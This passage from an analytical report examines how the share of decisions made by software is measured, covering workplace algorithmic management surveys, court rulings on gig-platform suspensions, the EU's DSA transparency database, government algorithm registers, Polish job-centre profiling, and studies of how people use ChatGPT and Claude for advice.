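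These decisions are hard to classify because the courier taps "accept" between the software's output and the delivery, so on a literal reading the job isn't fully automated. It makes more sense to treat the offer as the platform's decision, since a human dispatcher would otherwise have made it, and the acceptance as the courier's. Her choice still limits the software's influence over who delivers what. Riso and colleagues mention that platform workers reject orders strategically and that some fake their GPS location.

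Suppose a courier gets 15 offers an evening on 200 evenings a year, and is suspended once. That makes 3,000 decisions about which courier to offer a delivery, 3,000 about the fee and one about the suspension. If an employee approves the suspension and software does the rest, 6,000 of the 6,001 decisions (99.98%) are fully automated, yet the platform could truthfully say that a person made the decision that stopped her from working. The offers also matter in total, because if the software cut them from 15 an evening to ten at the same average fee, she could lose a third of her income without receiving a notice.

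At an ordinary employer, software more often prepares decisions for a manager. In a shop with 40 staff, it might forecast how busy each hour will be and draft next week's rota. The manager then changes two people's shifts and publishes the rota. Other programs record when staff clock in, count the items each cashier scans and rank the cashiers on a leaderboard.

De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of automation in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament. In assisted management, a manager reads a dashboard of performance figures and draws her own conclusions. In augmented management, software proposes a rota and she approves it. In automated management, software assigns the work itself. The researchers conclude, mainly from earlier research, that most current tools assist or augment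 managers rather than fully automate their decisions. They don't give the share of decisions made at any level.

The conclusion fits the shop, where no decision counts as fully automated because the manager clicked "publish". But for the 38 people she didn't move, she may have checked only whether the rota had gaps. As with the supervisor who approved 500 recommendations with one click, the record doesn't show how many of the 40 decisions she considered.

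### The OECD's 90%

The most widely cited figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. As Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, describe, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers between June and August 2024. The managers worked at firms with at least 20 employees in six countries. The interviewers asked about 15 kinds of tool: four that instruct workers, seven that monitor them and four that evaluate them. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the share of firms with at least one tool of each type:

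| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |

De Micheli and colleagues report a figure of 33% for basic monitoring tools in Europe, while the OECD reports 67% for monitoring. The 33% can't be the share of firms with any monitoring tool, because De Micheli and colleagues also report that 44% of European firms use software to track working time.

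In the United States, 76% of managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, according to the OECD's *AI and work*. European firms most often had three to five, and Japanese adopters usually had one. Very few American managers reported fewer than eight, so American firms seem to have either most of the tools or none, possibly because employers buy large packages that combine scheduling, time tracking and performance ratings. The OECD counted the tools a firm provides, which may include some that managers never use, such as a leaderboard. Some managers may also have answered yes out of habit when given a long list.

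These percentages are shares of firms, so a company that only tracks working time counts the same as one that uses software to punish slow workers. The definition also includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it, such as a time clock. This report wouldn't count those as coverage, because they produce no score, ranking or recommendation. None of the 15 tools is for dismissing workers. The closest is software for sanctioning poor performance, which 14% of firms across the six countries had, compared with 23% for software for rewarding good performance.

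The country totals also don't show large differences in what the tools do. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), reports that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, against 6% in the four European countries and 8% in Japan. The gap between the United States and Europe is 49 percentage points for this tool, but only 11 on the headline measure.

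It is harder to establish whether the tools make decisions or only inform them. The OECD's definition covers both full and partial automation, and its summary of the results doesn't separate them. Of the managers using the tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy in making them. The reported gain in autonomy suggests that these managers were still making the decisions themselves. However, the interviewers spoke only to people who still had a management job, so they could easily have missed decisions that no longer involve a manager.

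Some of the same managers reported problems that suggest the software does more than inform them. When asked about specific concerns, 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A manager who doesn't understand a recommendation can still ignore it, but if she acts on it, she is in much the same position as the underwriters at Bank B.

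### What workers say

The European Commission's research centre asked workers a question much closer to full automation. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked whether automatic systems, "with little or no human input", sometimes did things that managers usually do:

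| Practice | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Software allocates their shifts or hours | 24% |
| Software allocates their tasks | 21% |
| Software awards them points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Software ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| They must follow automated instructions | 10% |
| Software could cancel their shifts if their rating is too low | 7% |
| Software sets the speed of their work | 5% |
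| Software allocates work to them using customer ratings | 4% |

The 7% is probably the most important number here, because losing shifts means losing pay. But it counts people who work under such a rule, some of whom may never have lost a shift. The other rows have a similar problem because the question says "sometimes", so someone who gets one task a month from her phone counts the same as a warehouse worker who gets every task that way.

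People who used only mobile devices at work reported an average of 1.6 of the eight practices, compared with 0.9 for people who used only computers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that delivery apps' methods are spreading to ordinary workplaces through phones and tablets. Only about 2% of workers were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management the survey identified.

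Another survey from 2024, the European Working Conditions Survey by the EU agency Eurofound, gives a much lower figure for working hours. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (Eurofound, 2026) uses this survey and reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%.

The two surveys roughly agree on tasks (21% and 18%) but not on hours (24% and 10%), which may be due to their wording. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked about hours allocated automatically "via a digital device", such as a phone or an app. A cashier who gets her rota through an app cannot see who wrote it. If her manager drew it up by hand and uploaded it, she might still answer yes, but she would be less likely to say that a program determined her hours. She may have a better idea of whether a program sets her tasks, because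 a list that changes every few minutes is unlikely to come from a manager.

De Micheli and colleagues use the same Eurofound survey but report that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers. That figure is hard to derive from Eurofound's three percentages, which add up to 47%. If it counted everyone in at least one of the three groups, fewer than 5% of workers could belong to more than one. The overlap should be larger, because Eurofound finds monitoring and task allocation most common in the same sectors, such as finance and transport. The 42.3% includes workers who aren't employees, but it is probably also based on a broader question, since the study describes these workers' jobs as "influenced" by algorithmic management. The study's forecast of 55.5% exposure in the medium term starts from the same figure.

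### Why managers and workers disagree

De Micheli and colleagues compare four surveys from 2024 and conclude that no clear benchmark for the EU can come from them. With the research centre's survey and Eurofound's later analysis added, the results are:

| Survey | Who answered | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey | Managers, four EU countries | Firms with at least one of 15 tools | 79% |
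| EU survey on workplace risks | Establishments | Those using algorithmic management | 14.5% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Those who say their workplace uses it | 51.3% |
| Working Conditions Survey, Parliament study | Workers | Those whose work it influences | 42.3% |
| Working Conditions Survey, Eurofound | Employees | Those whose hours a program determines | 10% |
| Research centre survey | Workers | Those whose hours software allocates | 24% |

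Surveys of managers and workers disagree partly because the first count firms and the second count people. Suppose there are ten firms with 100 employees each, and eight of them use a scheduling tool for the 40 people in their warehouses. Managers would correctly report that 80% of firms have the tool, but it schedules only 320 of the 1,000 workers, or 32%. If a quarter of those 320 don't know that software is involved, only 24% of workers would report being scheduled by it.

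Workers may not know about the tools used to manage them. De Micheli and colleagues note that many managers believe their employees know about the tools, while surveys of workers suggest that a substantial number don't. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but the unions' committee points out that these firms mainly consulted managers.

Two surveys of employers disagree widely about how common algorithmic management is. In Italy, the OECD found it in 76% of firms and the EU's survey on workplace risks found it in 7.7%. The EU survey includes very small firms, which use it less, but even among companies with more than 250 employees its EU-wide figure is only 28%. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap to the OECD's broader question. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues similarly criticize the OECD's definition for combining firms that merely record working time with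 firms that use intrusive surveillance to direct and rate their staff.

Surveys of workers don't agree with one another either. Denmark had the highest exposure of any EU country in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but was below average in the Eurobarometer, at 47%. Finland had the highest share in the Eurobarometer, at 69.1%, but was slightly below average in the Working Conditions Survey, at 41.7%. A broader definition of algorithmic management would raise the percentages but should leave the countries in roughly the same order. The order differs between these surveys, which is a good reason not to read much into national rankings from any one survey.

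The research centre's survey seems the most useful of the five for counting decisions, because its questions cover specific practices and include human input. But it would also need to measure how often each practice happens. A weekly rota involves about 50 scheduling decisions a year for each worker, while a call centre worker might get 50 tasks in a day.

### "Six in ten managers"

The widely repeated claim that over 60% of managers use AI to make decisions about their staff comes from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. Resume Builder, a website that helps people write CVs, commissioned the polling platform Pollfish to survey 1,342 American managers online in June 2025. Respondents had to be at least 25, have direct reports and at least a two-year degree, live in a household earning $75,000 or more, and work at a company with more than 11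 employees. These filters would exclude many shift supervisors in shops, restaurants and warehouses.

The survey found that 65% of these managers used AI at work, and 94% of that group used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Multiplying the two gives 61%. The percentages for specific decisions apply to managers who already use AI to manage people, so they shrink when applied to everyone surveyed:

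| What managers use AI for | Of those who use AI to manage | Of all managers surveyed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Determining raises | 78% | 48% |
| Determining promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Determining layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Determining terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Letting AI decide without human input, often or always | 21% | 13% |

The headline's "half of managers" is therefore about right for promotions but too high for firing. Reports on the survey soon stopped distinguishing between the two columns. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who Deserves This Promotion?* reproduces an article from The Business Journals, which says that "78% of those surveyed" use AI to help determine raises. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) said managers trust AI to help with high-stakes decisions.

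"Using AI to determine" a raise could mean different things. Over half of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT, and almost all of those managing people with it used it to create training materials and draft development plans. A manager who asked a chatbot which of two employees to promote and followed its recommendation could answer yes, but so could one who chose the employee herself and asked the chatbot to tidy up her explanation. The software could have influenced who got promoted only in the first case.

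Some of the 13% of managers who said they often or always let AI make decisions without human input may have meant only that they rarely change its suggestions. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI, which requires looking at what it recommended. The 13% figure would be the most important finding if it held up, but it may partly reflect a high rate of agreement with the AI rather than fully automated decisions.

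The Resume Builder and OECD surveys measure quite different things, although both produce large numbers for the United States. The OECD's survey counts scheduling software that a firm installed in 2010, which Resume Builder's probably leaves out. If a manager consults ChatGPT about a pay rise but her employer provides no such tool, she could count in Resume Builder's survey and not in the OECD's.

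### Suspended accounts in court

Courts have had to decide whether a person took part in an automated dismissal. In a Dutch case, Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision, and Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account, so the drivers couldn't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the result, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the human review was much more than symbolic.

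Both rulings concerned the same work by Uber's reviewers, but a count would have recorded the decisions as human based on the first ruling and automated based on the second. By this report's definition, the decisions weren't fully automated if an employee acted on each file, however briefly. The appeal court's test was closer to whether the employees had any influence. The court also expected Uber to supply the evidence, which makes sense because only Uber could know what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

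Software can also cut someone's work without suspending them. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that a system the delivery company Deliveroo had used to rank its riders was discriminatory. Higher-ranked riders could book shifts first, and missing a booked shift lowered a rider's rank even if the reason was illness or a strike. A low rank could leave riders with only the hours that nobody else wanted, but a count of suspended accounts would not include them.

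Cases like these show that such automated decisions happen, but not how often. Nobody seems to publish how many accounts the platforms suspend each year, or how often a person is involved in the decision. The survey evidence on platforms is mostly about surveillance. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), a Eurofound survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers found that about 78% had their time tracked and 53% had their screens or keystrokes monitored, but these figures don't cover what the platforms decided with the data.

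### The EU's platform rules

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives them rights over the software that manages them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*): Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

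The directive avoids the problem that divided the Dutch courts. Its definition of automated decision-making systems, quoted by Riso and colleagues, covers software used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect platform workers, including those about recruitment, job assignments, pay, working time and account suspension. This test is close to what this report calls coverage, while Article 22 is closer to full automation. Riso and colleagues explain that the broader wording makes it harder for a platform to escape the rules by adding a token human check.

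An EU directive will require platforms to tell workers about their automated systems, and workers will be able to contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

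Where platforms comply, the full automation rate for suspensions should therefore be zero, but their software might influence suspensions as much as before. Suppose it flags 10,000 accounts for fraud in a year and reviewers suspend 9,700 of them. As with the lender's clerk who almost always agreed, the 97% wouldn't show whether the reviewers had examined the cases or clicked through the list. A platform could find out by mixing some unflagged accounts into the queue, presented in the same way as the others. It wouldn't carry out any resulting suspensions. If reviewers chose to suspend most of the unflagged accounts too, they would be relying on the flag rather than the evidence.

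The directive doesn't cover the shop assistant. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management in workplaces generally (European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025)). Workers outside the platforms can already use Article 22. But if De Micheli and colleagues are right that most tools assist managers, it will rarely help someone whose manager publishes whatever rota the software proposes, unless a court looks at how much the manager did before publishing it.

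## Content moderation and government decisions

Online platforms in the European Union have to publish how many decisions their software makes, which lenders and employers rarely have to do. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account must give the affected user a *statement of reasons*. It must also send a copy, without personal details, to a public database and mark whether the decision was fully automated.

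In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 records from the previous 180 days. It listed 367 active platforms and gave the share of fully automated decisions as 43%. Loans and jobs have no such figure, but this one depends heavily on one shopping service and on how each platform understands "fully automated".

### What a record contains

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields that platforms fill in. These are the most useful for counting decisions:

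| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit the content's visibility, stop payments, suspend the service, or suspend or close the account |
| Ground | The content is illegal, or it breaks the platform's terms |
| Source | A legal notice, a notice from an officially recognised expert body, another notification, or the platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
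| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |

If software detects a suspicious video and a moderator watches it and decides to remove it, only the detection is automated. The two automation fields therefore correspond roughly to coverage and full automation, and no field measures influence.

The database also leaves out the video itself, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so outsiders can't judge from a record whether the decision was right.

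Platforms report only restrictions, which is the bigger gap for a count of decisions. Suppose software checks a million new posts. It clears 980,000, removes 12,000 and sends 8,000 to moderators, who remove 5,000 of them. The database would receive 17,000 records, 71% of them fully automated, but software alone would have decided 992,000 cases, or 99.2%. Upstart's figure for personal loans has the opposite gap, because it covers loans made but not refusals.

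### One shopping service

Google Shopping, which displays products that shops submit, files more records than any social network. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million records from ten days in November 2023 and found that Google Shopping had filed 52.2% of them, followed by TikTok with 17.1%. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* (Maynard, August 2026) still attributed the large majority of the database to Google Shopping, and warned that almost any total across platforms mostly measures that one service.

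Most moderation decisions on Google Shopping seem to be minor. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 2.61 billion actions on the service in the first half of 2025. Of these, 2.39 billion (92%) are labelled "Data Defect", which presumably means faults in the information that shops supply, such as a missing price. Rejecting a listing because it has no price is more like checking that a form is complete than like censorship, though the shop can lose sales. Software detected all but about 102,000 of the 2.61 billion problems, and Google took most of the actions before the public could see the listing.

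A few of the actions were much more serious. Google restricted 4,666 accounts on its shopping service in those six months, which could cut a small retailer off from many of its customers. These restrictions were about one in 560,000 of the service's actions, so the overall automation rate would be almost the same whether people or software made all of them. Google also closed about 1.46 million accounts across all its products, nearly all for spam, which locked those users out of every Google service. The report lists the detection method for these closures as unknown.

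How Google Shopping fills in the form can greatly change the headline figure, even if the decisions themselves are identical. Suppose it files 60 of every 100 records, and other platforms mark 20 of the remaining 40 as fully automated. The total is then 20% if Google Shopping marks none of its 60 as fully automated, 43% if it marks 23, and 80% if it marks all of them.

Google Shopping may well have already changed how it marks its decisions. In the 2023 sample, Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping, AliExpress, Google Maps and TikTok marked most or all of their decisions as fully automated. If Google Shopping still filed most of the records and marked nearly all of them that way, the headline figure for fully automated decisions would be above 50%. It is 43%, so either Google Shopping now marks many of its decisions as partly automated or manual, or its share of the records has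 fallen.

The total is unstable too. In late June 2026, the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page showed 2.42 billion records for the preceding six months. By late August it showed 3.71 billion, 53% more. The rise seems more likely to come from a change in how a few marketplaces check or report their listings than from users behaving that much worse, though the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

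Separating the platforms would avoid most of this. The Commission publishes the underlying records, so a researcher could calculate what share of account closures each platform automated. Those shares would be far more relevant to consequential decisions than the 43%, if the platforms filled in the fields correctly.

### Two accounts of the same moderation

The DSA offers a way to check, because large platforms must also publish periodic reports on their moderation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared the two sources for eight social media platforms. They used all 353 million records that the platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023. The reports cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain gaps as large as these:

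| Platform | Fully automated, according to the database | Automated, according to the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0% | 94% of removed content |
| Instagram | 0% | 98% of removed content |
| TikTok | 95% | 45% of removed content, excluding adverts |
| X | 0% | 37% of actions on content, 74% of actions on accounts |

Facebook and Instagram marked nearly all their decisions as partly automated. They probably interpreted the form differently from their own reports. The official guidance defines a "fully automated" decision as one where the entire decision process took place without human intervention, but it doesn't specify what that process includes. Meta, which owns both platforms, has people check how accurate its software is. If those checks are part of the process, no decision is fully automated, even when software removes a post before anyone looks at it.

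Trujillo and colleagues recommend asking only whether a person dealt with the particular post or account. This test is sensible because people write, train or check nearly all software at some point. If that work counted as human involvement, almost no decisions would qualify as fully automated, in lending and trading as well as in content moderation.

X's discrepancies are harder to excuse. According to the database, X used no automation, yet it made every decision on the day the content appeared. X also filed about 466,000 records, while its report listed more than two million actions over a shorter period. TikTok had the opposite mismatch, with about twice as much automation in the database as in its report.

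A claim that automation dominates social media moderation can therefore depend on how one counts partly automated decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, studied 439 million records from the same eight platforms and concluded that software enforced the vast majority of decisions. But TikTok filed about 53% of the records in the first 100 days and marked 92% of its own as automated in both detection and decision. Those TikTok records make up about 48% of the eight platforms' total, and Facebook, Instagram and X added no such records. Reaching a vast majority probably requires including partly automated decisions, which may have involved a moderator.

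The European Commission tried to fix the inconsistencies by standardising the reports from July 2025. Platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million database records.

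Several earlier problems remained. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but still marked no records as fully automated. X still marked nearly all of its records as manual, even though it made decisions almost instantly. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but reported that software alone handled a very high share of decisions.

To allow for disagreement over the word "fully", Trujillo and colleagues also counted partly automated decisions in the database as fully automated when platforms had taken them on their own initiative to enforce their terms. The gaps between reported and recorded automation were then fairly small for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn still reported far more automation than their records showed, so a loose definition of "fully" can't explain all of the difference.

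The two sources should at least contain the same number of these decisions, and for some platforms they nearly do:

| Own-initiative decisions, second half of 2025 | Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
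| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, adverts | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

For users' content on YouTube, the report has roughly 176 times as many decisions as the database, so an automated share calculated from the database would leave out nearly all of those decisions. For YouTube's adverts, the two sources agree closely on the number of decisions but disagree widely on how many were automated, so matching totals aren't enough to show that the automated share is reliable.

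X's report had some of the best data, but its entries in the database were the worst. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two. If so, a company can know how much it automates and still publish a figure of zero.

Platforms must also state in the new reports how well their software performs, but a high accuracy figure can be misleading. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content and a *recall* of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches, so YouTube's software apparently missed almost all of them. Both numbers can be right, because if nearly every video was acceptable, a program that never removed anything would also be highly accurate. However, the recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way.

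### Fifty million reversals

Many appeals against moderation decisions succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%).

This proves that platforms abandoned a large number of their decisions, but 30% is not the error rate of moderation in general, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case and when the outcome matters to them. If the recent figure of 3.8 billion records in six months were typical, platforms would have made around 15 billion decisions in two years, and users would have appealed about 1% of them and won on about 0.3%. The true error rate could be close to 0.3% if nearly everyone with a good case appealed, or many times higher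 if most of them didn't.

It is also unclear how many of the 50 million were software's mistakes, because the Commission doesn't separate software's decisions from moderators' decisions. A reversal may not mean that the first decision was wrong, since a platform might restore a listing after the seller corrects it.

Someone who thinks a Google Maps review is defamatory can send Google a legal notice asking for its removal. Google reports that Maps received about 935,000 legal notices in the first half of 2025, nearly all of them alleging defamation, and that software processed 66% of them with no human involvement. Appeals changed 0.26% of the fully automated removals of allegedly defamatory local reviews.

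This 0.26% is a share of all such removals, so it is compatible with the Commission's 30%, which is a share of appeals. If reviewers had appealed one removal in 100, 26% of the appeals would have succeeded. The low figure might therefore mean that the software is very accurate, or that few people appeal the removal of a restaurant review.

Independent bodies can also settle disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. These cases are even less typical, because they come from users determined enough to take a dispute outside the platform.

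Appeals show what people change after software has acted. The DSA requires human involvement in handling complaints, as Kaushal and colleagues note, so a successful appeal works like a late override. The original removal was still fully automated if nobody acted before it took effect. To measure software's influence on the lasting outcome, however, a researcher would have to subtract the restored posts. This would require a link between each appeal and its original record, and a random sample of unappealed decisions for people to re-examine. The random sample would be more valuable because it would include users who never complained.

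### Government registers

Governments could report their own decisions in the way that the EU makes platforms report theirs. Instead, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands mostly publish lists of systems:

| | US federal AI inventory | UK algorithmic transparency records | Dutch algorithm register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | AI use cases at federal agencies | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Government algorithms, including simple rules as well as AI |
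| What it leaves out | Defence and intelligence uses, state and local government, and software that isn't AI | Security-sensitive tools, and those of councils and police forces that choose not to file | Sensitive systems, and any that a public body hasn't entered |
| Number of decisions | No standard field | A description of how often and how widely staff use the tool | No standard field |

The American inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 use cases when it was first published, and agencies marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Federal rules issued in April 2025 replaced the rights and safety labels with a single "high-impact" category, for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This is a reasonable way to find the important systems, but to apply the "principal basis" test, each agency must judge how much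 its software influences its staff, and few agencies are likely to have run an experiment to measure that influence.

The inventory also misses much of the government software that researchers have studied most closely. Counties run the child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and the pretrial scoring in Wisconsin, so neither belongs on a federal list.

The British template is the best of the three for counting decisions because it covers the scale of use and what staff do with the output. Its coverage of tools has been weak. Central government departments have had to file records since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 in January 2025. The low count could mean that departments use few such tools or that they are slow to report them.

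In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the country's register. The register also accepts algorithms that aren't AI, so its total could grow quickly while most AI systems were still missing.

Even a complete register would not be enough to calculate the share of decisions that software makes. One entry may cover a single decision a year or millions, as with the use cases in the Bank of England's survey. The register also leaves out decisions that officials make without software, so it provides no denominator.

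The number of entries in a register can change while the decisions stay the same. If 300 municipalities buy one program for processing parking permits, they might create 300 entries or share a single one. An agency that merges five fraud checks into one system would cut its entries from five to one. Registers still show that a system exists and whom to ask about it, which is probably what most people want from them.

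### Job-centre profiles in Poland

An entry in a register might reveal little, as an example from Poland shows. From 2014, Polish job centres had to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated a score and assigned the profile. People whom the system rated furthest from finding work were placed in the third profile, which gave them access to far fewer programmes.

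The clerk could change the profile, so a person formally made the decision, but clerks changed it in fewer than one case in 100. Critics of the system, including the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, attributed this partly to a lack of time and clerks' fear of having to justify a change to their supervisors.

The circumstances suggest that the clerks often deferred to the software, though the low override rate alone doesn't prove it. An American mortgage underwriter can judge an applicant without the software's recommendation, and lenders depart from it in 9% of cases. The Polish profiles were categories created by the scoring system, so clerks had less of an independent standard to apply. An agreement rate above 99% would be surprising if clerks regularly judged for themselves which of the three profiles fitted best.

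The override rate also misses anything clerks did before the computer calculated the score. Suppose a clerk thinks a man needs a training course open only to people in the second profile. If he gives a vague answer about his willingness to move for work, she can record it in a way that puts him in that profile. She has changed the outcome, but the records show no override. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the interviews with the answers clerks typed in.

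Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled against it because the government had specified the data it collected in a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required an act of parliament. The tribunal didn't base its ruling on whether the clerks or the computer had really made the decisions, although that had been one of the critics' main complaints. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

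Under the rules for the DSA database, a job centre could probably have marked each of these decisions as partly automated, since a clerk conducted the interview and could change the result. A government register would have given the whole system one entry and noted that staff had the final say. Neither record would have included the share of results that clerks changed, which Polish officials could calculate because their computers stored both the original profile and any change to it. Other governments could add that share to their registers, along with the number of cases each system handles in a year.

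## Advice from chatbots and actions by AI agents

Suppose a nurse gets a job offer in another city. She pastes it into ChatGPT with details of her rent and her partner's salary, and asks whether to accept. The chatbot advises against it, and she turns the job down. The hospital's records show that she declined, but not that a chatbot advised her to.

In the sectors covered so far, an organisation usually installs software for a named decision, and its records often contain both the recommendation and the outcome. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and the records of its advice and of the outcome can be held by different organisations. If a nurse asks it where she should work, OpenAI, which runs it, has the conversation but doesn't know what she did next, while the hospital knows what she did but never saw the conversation. An organisation can also lack a record of the advice its own staff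 get from chatbots. If an underwriter pastes a loan file into a chatbot on her phone, the bank will record her as the only decision maker, and an employer may likewise have no record that its managers asked a chatbot about pay rises.

### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined use of the consumer version of ChatGPT up to July 2025. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sorted messages by what the user wanted and classed 49% as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" (requests to produce something or complete a task) and 11% as "Expressing".

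The 49% includes messages that don't seek help with a decision. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints the sorting instructions, which define Asking as seeking information or advice that helps the user "be better informed or make better decisions". Someone who asks for the height of Everest is therefore in the same category as the nurse. Questions about facts, products and recipes, which are much like web searches, account for roughly 19 of the 49 percentage points, and the rest includes a lot of tutoring and how-to advice. Some messages classed as Doing also involve decisions. A user who asks for a draft shortlist of three suppliers is requesting a document, but the chatbot has to choose the suppliers.

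*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, handles this problem better by classifying the user's goal separately from what the AI does. If a buyer wants to choose a supplier and the AI explains two quotes, the goal is a decision but the AI's part is an explanation.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Asking is still the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work, among more than a billion users. People are over twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as elsewhere. A separate study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that Asking was the most common category in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, so it probably misses many of the conversations behind organisations' decisions.

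To protect privacy, the researchers in the 2025 study had a language model sort the messages instead of reading them themselves. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that the researchers checked the model against human judgement on only 149 conversations, and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. If the model had matched a human label in 80% of 149 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 74% and 86%. Collecting millions more conversations would not reduce this uncertainty, because the same model would sort them.

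### Delegated tasks

Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by how much of the task the user hands over. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction ("translate this document") and leaves the work to Claude, or only asks for corrections to the result. More collaborative conversations count as augmented. According to Anthropic, 45% of conversations on Claude's website and apps were automated in November 2025 and 52% were augmented. PPC Land reports that the augmented share was 53% in February 2026.

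These shares can also change quickly. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, and automated use briefly overtook augmented use.

Neither category measures decisions. Translating a menu counts as automated, while an hour spent discussing whether to leave a husband would probably count as augmented. The June 2026 report has a newer, more useful measure, which classifies the main thing each conversation produced. This was guidance in 11% of conversations, and more than 80% of those were personal. But this category could include advice on sleeping better as well as advice on changing jobs, so it doesn't show how many consequential decisions people brought to Claude.

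### Handing over judgement

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that users were giving up their own judgement. One of its measures, "action distortion potential", covers cases where someone largely hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values. In these cases, Claude most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a romantic partner, and the user appeared to send it unchanged.

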